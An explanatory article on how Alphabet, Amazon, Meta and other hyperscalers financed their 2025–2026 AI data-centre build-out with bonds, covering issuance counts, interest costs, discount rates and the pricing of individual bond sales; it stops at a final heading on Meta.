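In 2025 Alphabet could still choose whether to borrow. Its long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion that year, but it ended the year with $126.8 billion in cash (Gerut, 2026, *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*). Its free cash flow in the 12 months to September 2025 was about $73 billion. The five hyperscalers together held more cash than debt at the end of 2025.

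The five companies had long carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American firms, because their operations paid for most of their investment. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) is the best-known account of why this changed. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published the bulletin on 7 January. It attributes the change mainly to the scale of AI projects, which had become too large for operating cash flow alone, so the companies were turning to bonds, leases and loans. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, to play a fast-growing part.

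The companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at that point, so Aldasoro and colleagues were describing firms that borrowed before they ran short of cash. They wrote that these firms chose debt because data centres last a long time and new shares are an expensive way to pay for them. Companies also borrow for tax reasons and to keep cash in reserve.

With a long bond, a company can pay for a long-lived asset, such as a building, out of the income the asset produces over the following decades. Most of the hyperscalers' bonds in 2025 had maturities of more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

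However, most of the money goes on shorter-lived equipment, which it would not make sense to finance with a 30-year bond. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the building accounts for only a quarter of the cost of a new data centre. At Microsoft, about 75% of capex in July–September 2026 went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on its results.

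The hyperscalers borrow only part of the cost of what they build. Analysts expected the five to spend $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. A quarter of that is about $194 billion, not far below what the companies had raised from bonds by early September. So the companies could, roughly, be using long-term debt to pay for the buildings and operating cash flow to pay for the chips. Debt would match building costs much less closely if bond sales kept growing while spending shifted further towards chips.

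American companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit, within limits that depend on their earnings. At the federal rate of 21%, a bond that pays 5% costs the company 3.95% after tax. Companies cannot deduct dividends, so the tax system favours debt over new shares.

Tax is a weaker reason to borrow instead of spending cash in the bank. A company can deduct the interest it pays, but it also owes tax at the same rate on the interest its cash earns. If it borrows at 5.5% and earns 4% on its cash, borrowing instead of spending the cash costs it 1.5% a year before tax and still about 1.2% after.

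On $10 billion, that 1.2% is about $120 million a year, or less than 0.5% of Alphabet's profit in a single quarter. That is a small cost for keeping cash in reserve. Alphabet's 2026 capex plan of roughly $200 billion would use up its $126.8 billion reserve in less than eight months if no other money came in.

The companies have also made commitments that they can't easily cancel. Gerut reports that in February the rating agency Moody's put the five hyperscalers' total commitments at $969 billion, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun. A company that spends its savings first may later have to borrow when bond investors are nervous. Those that borrowed before March 2026 avoided the wartime rise in Treasury yields, though they could hardly have planned for it.

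Borrowing avoids diluting existing shareholders. When a company sells new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the business. Somebody who owns 1 of 100 shares has a claim on 1% of future profits. If the company sells five more shares, that falls to about 0.95%. If it borrows instead, it pays bondholders fixed interest, and existing shareholders keep whatever the investment earns beyond that. Aldasoro and colleagues add that AI companies' share prices are volatile and that a large share sale may be possible only for short periods.

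For the largest companies, dilution is a modest problem. The $12.4 billion of shares Alphabet sold in the third quarter was about a third of one percent of the company, which was worth about $3.6 trillion in March. Alphabet also stopped buybacks, which saves cash without diluting anybody. The case for debt is strongest when managers are confident that the new data centres will earn well above the interest rate, because shareholders keep the difference, though they also bear the loss if the data centres earn less than that rate.

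Competition is the most likely reason the companies didn't build more slowly and stay within their cash flow, a choice the reasons above don't explain. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reports that in July the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul described a contest for a "few dominant positions", in which companies commit too much too early. Gerut similarly says the companies think being left behind would hurt them more than being wrong about AI.

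Concern in BIS publications grew during the year. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate, and noted that AI investment, at about 1% of American GDP, was half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. By July, Rungcharoenkitkul ranked the build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in American history. A BIS report that Quartz (2026) covered in June also pointed to circular deals, in which chipmakers or hyperscalers buy stakes in AI companies that then commit to buying chips or computing power. Because of these deals, a hyperscaler's future cash flow may depend partly on customers it helped to finance.

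### How much they borrowed

The five largest hyperscalers sold an average of about $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures quoted in 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The total for 2026 was already $82 billion by 10 March, the day of Amazon's $37 billion sale. IANS's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026) covers a note by Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, which put the total at $223 billion by early September. That is about eight times the yearly average for 2020 to 2024.

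Other counts differ by tens of billions of dollars. Vanguard's is the lowest, and the news agency AFP's, in The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), is by far the highest.

| Who counted | Whose borrowing | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Five hyperscalers | $93.3 billion | $132 billion by 31 July |
| Bloomberg | Hyperscalers | $108 billion | Nearly $220 billion by 17 August |
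| Jefferies | Hyperscalers | $108 billion | $223 billion by early September |
| Bank of America | Five largest hyperscalers | $121 billion | – |
| AFP | Technology sector | – | About $500 billion by the end of September |

Vanguard's total for 2026 is almost $90 billion lower than Bloomberg's, and differences in coverage appear to explain most of the gap. Vanguard's total stops at the end of July, so it excludes the $25 billion of dollar bonds that Alphabet sold in August. It also appears to cover only the US market, since Vanguard compares its totals with the supply of US investment-grade bonds. Alphabet alone raised about $32 billion in other currencies between February and May, including sterling, Swiss francs, euros, Canadian dollars and yen. Adding these two amounts brings Vanguard's figure to about $189 billion. Foreign-currency sales by other companies probably account for much of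 the remaining gap.

AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, gave a lower figure of $160 billion for the same reason. It counted only dollar bonds from five companies. Adding Alphabet's August sale to Vanguard's $132 billion gives a similar total, $157 billion.

The counts for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Bank of America's total is $28 billion higher than Vanguard's, but its average for 2020 to 2024 is lower than Vanguard's average of $35 billion. One firm using a wider definition throughout would not explain both differences. The disagreement has little effect on the trend. On Vanguard's figures, the five companies' share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026.

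The one check against a company's own accounts suggests that the higher counts are right, at least for Alphabet. Wood put Alphabet's August borrowing at $29 billion, and the company reported selling $28.7 billion of bonds in the whole of July–September.

AFP's $500 billion covers a much wider group, including chipmakers and specialist cloud companies, and may count loans as well as bonds. AFP says this borrowing grew from "next to nothing in 2024", which can't be true of all technology debt, because the five hyperscalers alone sold $20 billion of bonds that year by Vanguard's count. The figure makes more sense as a total for AI-related debt, which would put it in line with Morgan Stanley's forecast, also quoted by 金融界, of nearly $570 billion of such debt worldwide in 2026. Adding it to the hyperscaler totals would count their borrowing twice.

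Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion of borrowing in 2027, according to AFP. That is more than the five hyperscalers' expected capex for the year, which is $1.08 trillion based on Vanguard's figures, and operating cash flow will pay for a large part of that capex. Goldman's forecast must therefore include many other borrowers, or debt that replaces older debt. The hyperscalers themselves should need to borrow far less new money.

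## How a rise in yields becomes a cost to the borrower

Higher yields raise a company's interest bill only when the rate on its debt is set or reset. A new bond's rate is set when the bond is sold, and a floating-rate loan resets every few months. An old bond with a fixed coupon keeps its rate until maturity, so higher yields add to the interest bill only if the company then borrows again to replace the money. Alphabet and Amazon, whose accounts show this best, had few old bonds maturing in 2026 but were selling many new ones.

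### New, old and floating-rate debt

One of Amazon's bonds has a 1.5% coupon and matures in June 2030. It yielded about 4.4% in mid-May 2026, according to FXStreet's *How long can AI ignore yields?*, but Amazon still pays only $15 million a year in interest on each $1 billion of the bond. Replacing that $1 billion at the May yield would cost about $44 million a year. Amazon doesn't have to replace the bond until 2030, and most of the difference dates from the Fed's rate rises after 2022, not from the war.

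Most of Amazon's older debt is not due for years. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its 2025 accounts lists $108.2 billion of principal and interest due on long-term debt, $73.5 billion of it after 2030. Amazon had to repay only about $2.8 billion of principal in 2026 and $8.8 billion in 2027. Replacing all of that principal with bonds costing half a percentage point more than before the war would add $58 million a year in interest.

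Alphabet's debt was much newer. The table shows what it owed at the end of June, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator.

| Alphabet's debt, by year of sale | Amount, $ billion | Coupons |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar notes from 2016, due 2026 | 2.0 | 2.00% |
| Dollar notes from 2020, due 2027–2060 | 9.0 | 0.80% to 2.25% |
| Dollar notes from 2025, due 2028–2075 | 22.5 | 3.88% to 5.70% |
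| Euro notes from 2025, due 2028–2064 | 15.1 | 2.38% to 4.38% |
| Dollar notes from 2026, due 2029–2066 | 20.0 | 3.70% to 5.75% |
| Notes in other currencies from 2026, due 2029–2126 | 30.8 | 0.43% to 6.13% |
| Other | 1.7 | – |

Only about $1.8 billion of this $101.1 billion has a floating rate, so a one-point rise in short-term rates would cost Alphabet about $18 million a year. Alphabet pays $40 million a year in interest on its notes due in 2026. Replacing them at 5% would raise that to $100 million. If the war had added half a point to that rate, it would account for $10 million of the $60 million increase.

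Alphabet sold dollar notes in February 2026 and did not sell any more until August, so none of the dollar notes in the table were sold at wartime yields.

New bonds are where the higher rates matter. As an illustration, take a company that borrows $37 billion, the amount Amazon raised on 10 March, at half a point more than it would otherwise have paid:

**$37 billion × 0.5% = $185 million a year**

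The company pays this extra interest every year until the bonds mature. Amazon probably paid less extra interest than that, because Treasury yields had made only part of their March rise by the day it sold its bonds. Even the full $185 million would be small for Amazon, which reported operating income of $28.1 billion for July–September, or about $305 million a day.

### What softens the increase

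These companies are also lenders, since they earn interest on their cash and securities. From April to June, Alphabet earned $1.43 billion in interest and had an interest expense of $1.28 billion. A year earlier it had earned $1.05 billion against an expense of $0.26 billion, so the surplus shrank from $789 million to $152 million. Meta (2026) reported $81.6 billion of cash and securities and $58.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025. By the end of June it had $90.3 billion and $83.7 billion, so the difference also shrank, from about $23 billion to less than $7 billion.

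Cash was a weak hedge against the 2026 rise in yields because it mostly earns short-term rates, which rose later in the year than the long-term yields that set the cost of new bonds.

Tax relief is more dependable. It cuts the $185 million in the illustration to $146 million, as long as the company has enough taxable profit.

A company can also fix part of its cost before it sells a bond. In a rate lock, a bank pays the company if Treasury yields rise before the sale, and the company pays the bank if they fall. The payment offsets the change in the coupon. But the company has to sign the contract before yields rise, so a lock arranged in April would not have recovered any of the March increase. In Alphabet's accounts, the interest-rate contracts that it treats as hedges of future payments added only $2 million to income in the first half of 2026.

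Borrowing for a shorter time usually costs less. On 2 December the 10-year Treasury yield was 0.35 percentage points below the 30-year yield. A company borrowing $10 billion would therefore save $35 million a year by issuing a 10-year bond instead of a 30-year one, before counting any difference in credit spread. But it would have to refinance 20 years earlier, when rates could be higher. That is a real risk if the money pays for a building that will be used for decades, but a small one if it pays for chips, which are usually replaced within 10 years.

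Borrowing abroad appears to save the most. The bonds that Alphabet sold in other currencies in the first half of 2026 have an average coupon of about 3.8%, compared with 4.8% on its dollar bonds. On $30.8 billion, the difference is about $300 million a year. The Swiss franc bonds have an average coupon of 1.06%.

The actual saving is smaller than the difference in interest, because a company that borrows francs has to repay francs. If it converts them to dollars and pays a bank to fix the exchange rate for repayment, the cost of that contract cancels most of the difference. Without that contract, it loses money when the franc rises. Alphabet has a better reason than most companies to borrow abroad because it owns large foreign businesses, and it treats $23.8 billion of its foreign-currency debt as a hedge for its investments in them. The war also pushed up yields abroad. FXStreet described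 energy prices raising inflation in Japan and the euro area, with Japan's 10-year yield climbing to about 2.75% in May.

### The companies' interest bills

Alphabet's interest expense in April–June was almost five times what it had been a year earlier, but the reported figure is a poor guide to the cost of its bonds, partly because it leaves out $363 million of interest that Alphabet capitalised. Accounting rules require a company to add interest on money tied up in construction to the cost of the building, so that interest reduces profit later, through depreciation. Including the capitalised amount, Alphabet's interest cost was $1.64 billion, more than it earned in interest.

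The second correction goes the other way, because bonds can't account for all of that $1.64 billion. Alphabet's debt at the end of June cost about $4 billion a year in interest, or $1 billion a quarter, using the middle of each coupon range where the company gives no average. Much of the remaining $0.6 billion may be interest on a European antitrust fine of €4.1 billion, or about $4.7 billion. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion in July to settle the fine and its accrued interest.

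A better estimate of Alphabet's debt cost is therefore about $1 billion a quarter, or 2.5% of its operating income. Nearly all the growth in that cost came from borrowing more. The bonds Alphabet sold in the first half of 2026 cost it about $2.1 billion a year. If the war had added half a percentage point to the rate on every one of them, which is impossible given the dates, it would account for about $250 million of that. At an assumed rate of 5%, the $28.7 billion of notes that Rijo reports for the third quarter would add $1.4 billion a year, and half a percentage point would account for $144 million of that.

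Amazon's figures are similar. Subtracting principal from the payments it listed for 2026 gives about $2.4 billion of interest on the debt it had at the end of 2025. It raised another $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first three months of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). At 5%, the new debt would cost $2.7 billion a year in interest, more than doubling Amazon's interest bill. An extra half point on the new debt would add $267 million a year, a tenth of that amount.

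Oracle was far less able than Alphabet to absorb higher rates. It had borrowings of about $108 billion late in 2025, slightly more than Alphabet had in June 2026. Its interest expense in June–August 2025 was $923 million, or 22% of its operating income. Operating income rose to $6.7 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Oracle (2026). If Oracle eventually refinanced all $108 billion at rates one percentage point higher, it would pay an extra $1.1 billion a year, or about 4% of operating income at that quarter's pace. The same increase on all of Alphabet's debt would equal about 0.6% of its operating income.

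A second illustration shows the scale for the industry. Suppose companies borrow $500 billion to build data centres and pay one percentage point more than before the war:

**$500 billion × 1% = $5 billion a year**

The $5 billion is about 0.8% of the $630 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026. In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, which lowers the share to about 0.7%.

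The percentage understates the cost because the companies spend the $630 billion once but pay the $5 billion in extra interest every year. Over ten years, the extra interest comes to $50 billion. Discounted at 5% a year, that is equivalent to paying about $39 billion at the start, or 6% of the $630 billion.

The $500 billion in the illustration is more than twice what the hyperscalers had raised from bonds by early September, so it fits the wider group of borrowers better. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, reported that debt for the build-out had passed $680 billion by October. An extra percentage point of interest on that debt would come to $6.8 billion a year, but weaker companies would pay a large part of it.

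### Why rates matter more for buildings and power than for chips

To see what an asset has to earn, it is useful to imagine that the company repays its loan in equal annual payments over the asset's life, as with a household mortgage, and not all at the end, as with a bond. The annual payment is

**A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

where P is the amount borrowed, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Each payment covers that year's interest and some of the principal. With a short loan most of the payment is principal, which doesn't depend on the interest rate. With a long loan much more of it is interest.

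As a third illustration, the table shows the annual payment on $1 billion.

| Time to repay | At 5% | At 6% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, as for chips | $231.0 million | $237.4 million | 2.8% |
| 20 years, as for a building | $80.2 million | $87.2 million | 8.7% |

The annual increase is almost the same in dollars, at $6.4 million and $6.9 million. But the building's owner pays it for 20 years instead of five, and it is a much larger share of what the building has to earn. A rise in rates therefore affects the decision to construct a building more than the decision to fill it with chips.

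Under the rule of thumb that Aldasoro and colleagues cite, the building is a quarter of a data centre's cost, so a one-point rise would increase the annual payment for the whole data centre by about 3.4%. Alphabet's accounts suggest a larger share for buildings, since servers and network equipment make up only about 60% of its technical infrastructure. With that split, the increase would be 3.9%. The accounts probably overstate the share of new spending that goes into buildings, because buildings stay on the books long after a company has scrapped the first servers inside them.

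How long the chips last matters far more than a one-point rise in interest rates. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation and amortisation expense that year. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. At 5% interest, repaying $1 billion over five years instead of six raises the annual payment by 17%, from $197 million to $231 million. This is about six times the effect of the one-point rise in rates.

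At the other extreme, Alphabet's energy contracts run for up to 26 years, and most require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. A rise in the interest rate from 5% to 6% increases the annual payment on a 26-year loan by 10.6%. The developer of a power plant usually borrows the money, so higher rates affect the technology company mainly through the price in its next contract. But sometimes the technology company owns the developer. In March, for example, Alphabet completed its $5.9 billion purchase of Intersect, a renewable energy developer.

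### Discount rates and delayed revenue

Higher rates can also affect a project that a company pays for entirely in cash. The company could have put the cash into Treasuries or returned it to shareholders, who could have bought Treasuries themselves. When Treasury yields rise, a data centre has to earn more to be the better use of the money.

Companies and investors allow for this by discounting. Revenue of C dollars that arrives in t years has a present value of

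**C / (1 + r)ᵗ**

where r is the discount rate, the annual return that investors could expect from something equally risky. At 8%, $100 million due in ten years is worth $46.3 million today, and at 9% it is worth $42.2 million, almost 9% less. The same change takes less than 1% off revenue due in one year. AI investments depend heavily on revenue that companies expect years from now, which makes their value sensitive to rates.

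The discount rate for a project is higher than the company's bond yield because shareholders take more risk than bondholders and expect a higher return. A common method is to average the costs of debt and equity, weighted by how much of the company's money comes from each. Suppose a company gets a fifth of its money from debt at 5%, which costs 3.95% after tax, and the rest from shareholders who want 9%. The average is 8%. If only the interest rate on the debt rises by a point, the average rises by 0.16 points. If shareholders also want a point more because Treasuries pay a point more, the average rises by 0.96 points, to almost 9%.

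If shareholders also demand a higher return, the increase applies to every dollar of capex, not just the borrowed part. A $1 billion project with ten years of level income would then have to earn $155.8 million a year instead of $149 million. Otherwise, the war barely changes the required return for companies with as little debt as Alphabet.

Even this is less serious than late revenue. Suppose a company has already paid for a data centre and its customers arrive two years late but then pay as much, for as long, as planned. At a discount rate of 8%, the delay reduces the present value of the revenue by 14.3%. The table compares that loss with the effect of raising the discount rate to 9% with no delay.

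| Expected revenue | Loss from a rate of 9% instead of 8% | Loss from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Level for 10 years | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| Level for 20 years | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Level for ever | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| Growing 3% a year for ever | 16.7% | 14.3% |

For a single data centre, which earns revenue for a limited time, the delay is clearly worse than higher rates, and worse still if the equipment ages during the delay. If the data centre would have earned revenue for ten years and loses all revenue from the first two, its present value falls by 26.6%, about six times the loss from higher rates.

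Delays are a real possibility because data centres take years to build. Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. These assets were still under construction or waiting for assembly, so they weren't yet earning anything. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity, Fitzgerald reports. Microsoft could postpone that spending along with the revenue, which a company can't do if its building is finished but has no power supply.

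The last row of the table is closer to how investors value a whole technology company, since they expect its revenue to keep growing for decades. In that row, a one-point rise in the discount rate reduces value more than a two-year delay does. So in theory, the war should have hurt these companies' shares more than their construction plans.

Share prices did not follow the theory closely. In mid-May the S&P 500 and Nasdaq reached record highs while yields were rising, which FXStreet attributed to investors' confidence in AI revenue. It also noted that technology shares had done well when the Fed raised rates after 2022, partly because the companies then had plenty of free cash flow and little debt, an advantage they were now losing. In June, PGIM's *Tech Volatility Returns as Rate Outlook Shifts* (2026) linked renewed volatility in technology shares to the prospect of Fed rate rises, which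 it said could make borrowing more expensive for companies building AI. For the largest companies, a higher discount rate on decades of expected growth could explain a big move in their shares, but the extra interest is too small to do so.

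## What bond buyers charged from March to November 2026

As 2026 went on, Treasury yields rose and investors also charged the hyperscalers wider credit spreads. Amazon's spreads widened slightly between March and July, and Meta's had widened substantially by November.

### How banks sell a large bond

A large company usually sells its bonds in a single day. In the morning, its banks announce the maturities on offer and suggest an initial spread over Treasuries for each, known as price guidance. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt* lists the guidance for Amazon's sale on 10 March. The suggested spreads ranged from 55 basis points on the 2-year notes to 155 on the 50-year, with 100 on the 10-year and 130 on the 30-year.

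Investors then send orders to the banks, which collect them in an order book. If the orders far exceed the amount for sale, the banks cut the spread, which traders call tightening. Some investors reduce or withdraw their orders as the spread falls, and the banks stop when a further cut would lose too many buyers. The market sets the Treasury yield, so the company and its investors bargain only over the spread.

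Banks cut the spread on Amazon's dollar bonds by about 25 basis points at most maturities, according to Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management quoted in *US and Middle East bond issuance separated by Iran war* (Barnes, 2026). On $37 billion, that is worth $92.5 million a year, but Amazon gained less than this because banks start with a generous offer and expect to reduce it. The new-issue concession is a better measure of what the size of the sale cost. Owen put it at 5 to 10 basis points, or $18.5 million to $37 million a year.

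The cover ratio depends on when the orders are counted. Amazon's ratio of 3.4 in March used the peak of about $126 billion. MUFG (2026), a Japanese bank, put the final order book at $119 billion, which gives a ratio of 3.2. Which company holds the record also depends on this choice. Owen placed Amazon's order book just behind the one Oracle had drawn in February, while MUFG ranked Amazon's first among final order books, ahead of Meta's from October 2025. The DESK's *Origination* put Meta's orders at $125 billion, but MUFG put the final book at $116 billion.

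### The days on which companies could borrow in March

On Monday 9 March no company sold investment-grade bonds in the United States, because oil prices had jumped by 30%. Markets in Asia and Europe steadied overnight. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) reported that Amazon announced a bond sale in dollars and euros at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York.

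By then it was too late to sell the euro bonds that day. Alphabet had avoided this problem in February by starting in Europe and adding dollars when New York opened. Amazon's bankers preferred to sell the dollar bonds first while the market was calm, and accepted the risk of waiting until Wednesday for the euros. Amazon raised $37 billion and then €14.5 billion, together worth $53.8 billion, which beat a corporate record Verizon had set in 2013. Orders for the two parts totaled $158 billion. Subtracting the dollar orders leaves $32 billion to $39 billion for the euro bonds, about twice the amount sold.

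IFR reported that Amazon was raising cash for an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as well as for data centres.

Honeywell Aerospace sold $16 billion of bonds on the same Tuesday, bringing the day's total to $66 billion and breaking the 2013 record of $52 billion. Bloomberg Law's *From Amazon to Airbnb, US Blue-Chip Bond Sales Flirt With Record* (2026) put the week's total at $115 billion, just short of the 2020 record. Banks had expected about $60 billion. Only 23 companies sold bonds, roughly half as many as in the record week, so the total depended on a few very large sales.

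One of those sales went poorly. Salesforce, a business software company, borrowed $25 billion to buy back its own shares, and investors' final orders totaled less than 1.5 times that amount. According to a Bloomberg story in Gulf Times, investors disliked the purpose of the loan and feared that AI would damage Salesforce's business. Amazon's final orders in the same week were 3.2 times the amount it borrowed, so the war can't be the main reason for the weak demand for Salesforce's bonds.

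The war affected prices across the market. Spreads on investment-grade bonds reached their widest since May 2025, and concessions were well above the year's average. Investors in these bonds had lost 2.13% since the start of March.

The following week, companies again stopped selling investment-grade bonds, with no sales for three sessions after Tuesday 17 March. The Federal Reserve meeting, whose decision was announced on Wednesday, does not explain why nobody borrowed on Thursday or Friday. Companies often avoid the days around a Fed meeting, but banks had already allowed for this one when they predicted about $40 billion of sales that week.

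Sales resumed on Monday 23 March, after President Trump postponed strikes on Iranian energy infrastructure. Six companies raised a combined $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *High-Grade Borrowers Jump Back Into Bond Market After Halt* (2026), which reported that borrowers had narrower windows for selling bonds that month. So in its first weeks, the war limited when companies could borrow more clearly than how much.

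Waiting a few days is a small problem for a company like Amazon, which has plenty of cash, and a bigger one for a company with a bond about to mature. But days when the market is closed give any large borrower a reason to borrow more when it is open. Amazon first planned to raise $25 billion to $30 billion in dollars, then increased that to $37 billion after seeing the orders.

### What Amazon paid in March

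On 10 March, the 10-year Treasury yield, which forms part of Amazon's borrowing cost, was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points above its prewar level. If the spread on Amazon's 10-year bonds finished 25 basis points below guidance, at about 75 basis points, Amazon borrowed for ten years at between 4.8% and 5%.

The spread had also risen since Amazon's previous dollar sale, in November 2025. Amazon borrowed $15 billion then, and its 40-year bonds paid 0.85 percentage points over Treasuries, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. Orders peaked near $80 billion, about 5.3 times the amount sold. In March 2026 the guidance for 40-year bonds was 1.45 points, so the final spread was probably about 1.2 points, 0.35 points higher than in November.

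Some of that increase came from the war, which widened spreads for all borrowers. But Amazon was also borrowing two and a half times as much in dollars as it had in November, and had since announced $200 billion of capital spending. The sale does not show how much each factor contributed.

A Bloomberg Opinion column, Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap — For a Reason* (2026), predicted that demand for such sales would soon reach a limit because investors would worry about holding too much debt from one sector if AI failed to produce the promised revenue. This limit has little to do with oil. A fund comfortable with Amazon's credit may still not want 10% of its money in companies that would all suffer if AI revenue fell short.

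Demand held up through April, when Meta sold $25 billion of bonds and orders peaked at $96 billion, 3.8 times the amount sold. The spread on Meta's 30-year bonds was a little over 1.3 percentage points, judging by a comparison investors made in November.

In May Amazon borrowed in Swiss francs at a low yield but a wide spread. cash.ch (2026), a Swiss financial site, lists a bond of about 25 years with a coupon of 2.08%. Its spread over Swiss government bonds was 1.53 percentage points, so the Swiss government was paying about 0.55% at that maturity. Amazon's 30-year dollar spread in March had been only about 1.05 points. The franc bond's yield was low because Swiss rates were low, and Swiss investors charged Amazon no less for credit risk than dollar investors had.

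### Amazon's July sale

Amazon returned to the dollar market on 7 July, selling $25 billion of bonds in eight parts with maturities of three to 40 years. Bank of America called the sale a surprise and considered it the weakest by a hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025. *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds to complete the sale.

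The extra yield on Amazon's longest bonds in July was two to four times the concession Owen had estimated in March for all its maturities. The comparison is slightly unfair because the longest bonds are usually harder to sell. The final spread on Amazon's 40-year bonds rose much less, by about 0.05 percentage points from March, to 1.25 points over Treasuries in July.

The concession is measured from the company's existing bonds, so a larger one can produce nearly the same spread if those bonds' spreads have fallen. If a 40-year bond with a 20-basis-point concession had a spread of 1.25 points, comparable old Amazon bonds were trading at a spread of about 1.05 points just before the sale. The same calculation for March gives 1.1 to 1.15 points. So investors had become slightly more comfortable with Amazon's old debt over the spring, and the sale then reversed that. Spreads on hyperscalers'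 existing bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points on the day of the sale, as investors sold old bonds or marked them down to match the new ones.

Bank of America reported that orders in July came to 2.5 times the amount sold, compared with 3.2 times in March. The actual fall was larger, because the two figures appear to come from different stages of the sale. The March figure matches Amazon's final order book. According to Bloomberg, July orders peaked at $62 billion, which gives the 2.5 ratio, then dropped to about $41 billion after the banks cut the spread.

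| Amazon's dollar sale | Peak orders | Final orders | Cover ratio at peak | Final cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March, $37 billion | $126 billion | $119 billion | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 7 July, $25 billion | $62 billion | $41 billion | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The cover ratio, based on final orders, halved from March to July. In March the banks cut the spread by about 25 basis points during the day and lost 6% of the orders. In July they cut the spread on the longest bonds by 20 basis points and lost a third of the orders, because many buyers wanted Amazon's debt only at the wider spread first offered.

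Torsten Slok of Apollo found the same decline across the hyperscalers. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, reports that their cover ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, while the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point. This is the best evidence that the war did not cause the decline, because higher Treasury yields and inflation worries affect every company's bonds and should have reduced demand for all of them.

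The supply of new bonds explains the difference better. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had sold $25 billion of bonds in June, and the rocket and AI company SpaceX had sold another $25 billion shortly after listing its shares. Amazon alone had issued $92 billion of debt since January. JPMorgan strategists attributed the wider spreads to investors trying to price in an accelerating pace of sales. An investor who expects many more bonds from the same companies has good reason to demand a higher spread now, because each new sale can reduce the value of the bonds the investor already owns.

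Slok's figures exaggerate the trend. Hyperscalers complete only a few large dollar bond sales in most months, so one surprise from a company that has already borrowed heavily can lower the ratio sharply. Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back" but did not think the pushback was very significant.

### Alphabet's August sale

Demand recovered within a month. Alphabet sold about $25 billion of dollar bonds on 6 August, and orders peaked at about $115 billion, according to Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs*. Peak orders were 4.6 times the amount sold, compared with 2.5 times for Amazon in July.

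Technology bond prices fell in the weeks between the two sales, partly because Alphabet had raised its spending plans, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). Spreads on SpaceX's new bonds widened. Demand for a Texas data centre financing linked to Meta was so weak that its banks could not lower the spread they first proposed, which is rare for investment-grade debt.

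Advisor Perspectives (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report before Alphabet's sale, attributed the better mood in August partly to falling Treasury yields, whereas Tipp and Owen's view in March was that high yields bring buyers into company bonds. Both can be true because investors like high yields but lose money on bonds they already hold while yields are rising, as they were in March, and may stop buying until the rise is over. If so, the war could reduce demand for company bonds for a few weeks at a time even though the higher yields eventually attracted buyers.

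Alphabet still had to offer investors extra yield, known as a concession. Its banks initially proposed a spread of about 1.55 percentage points on the longest bonds and concessions of up to 0.4 points across the sale, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* (2026). Analysts later put the final concession at 0.1 to 0.15 points. If the longest bonds started with a concession near 0.4 points, the banks cut their spread by 0.25 to 0.3 points, to about 1.25 to 1.3.

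Alphabet's August bonds had coupons of 5.45% for those due in 2036 and 6.375% for those due in 2056, according to The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race*. The dollar bonds it sold in February, before the war, had coupons of no more than 5.75%, including those due in 2066.

Alphabet also told bond dealers that it planned to sell dollar debt twice a year. This may have helped, since investors who know when the next sale is coming can set money aside for it. Amazon had given no such notice in July. But Alphabet has a stronger credit rating than Amazon and had not sold dollar bonds for six months, so its plan was probably not the main reason for the better response.

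### Meta pays more than 7%

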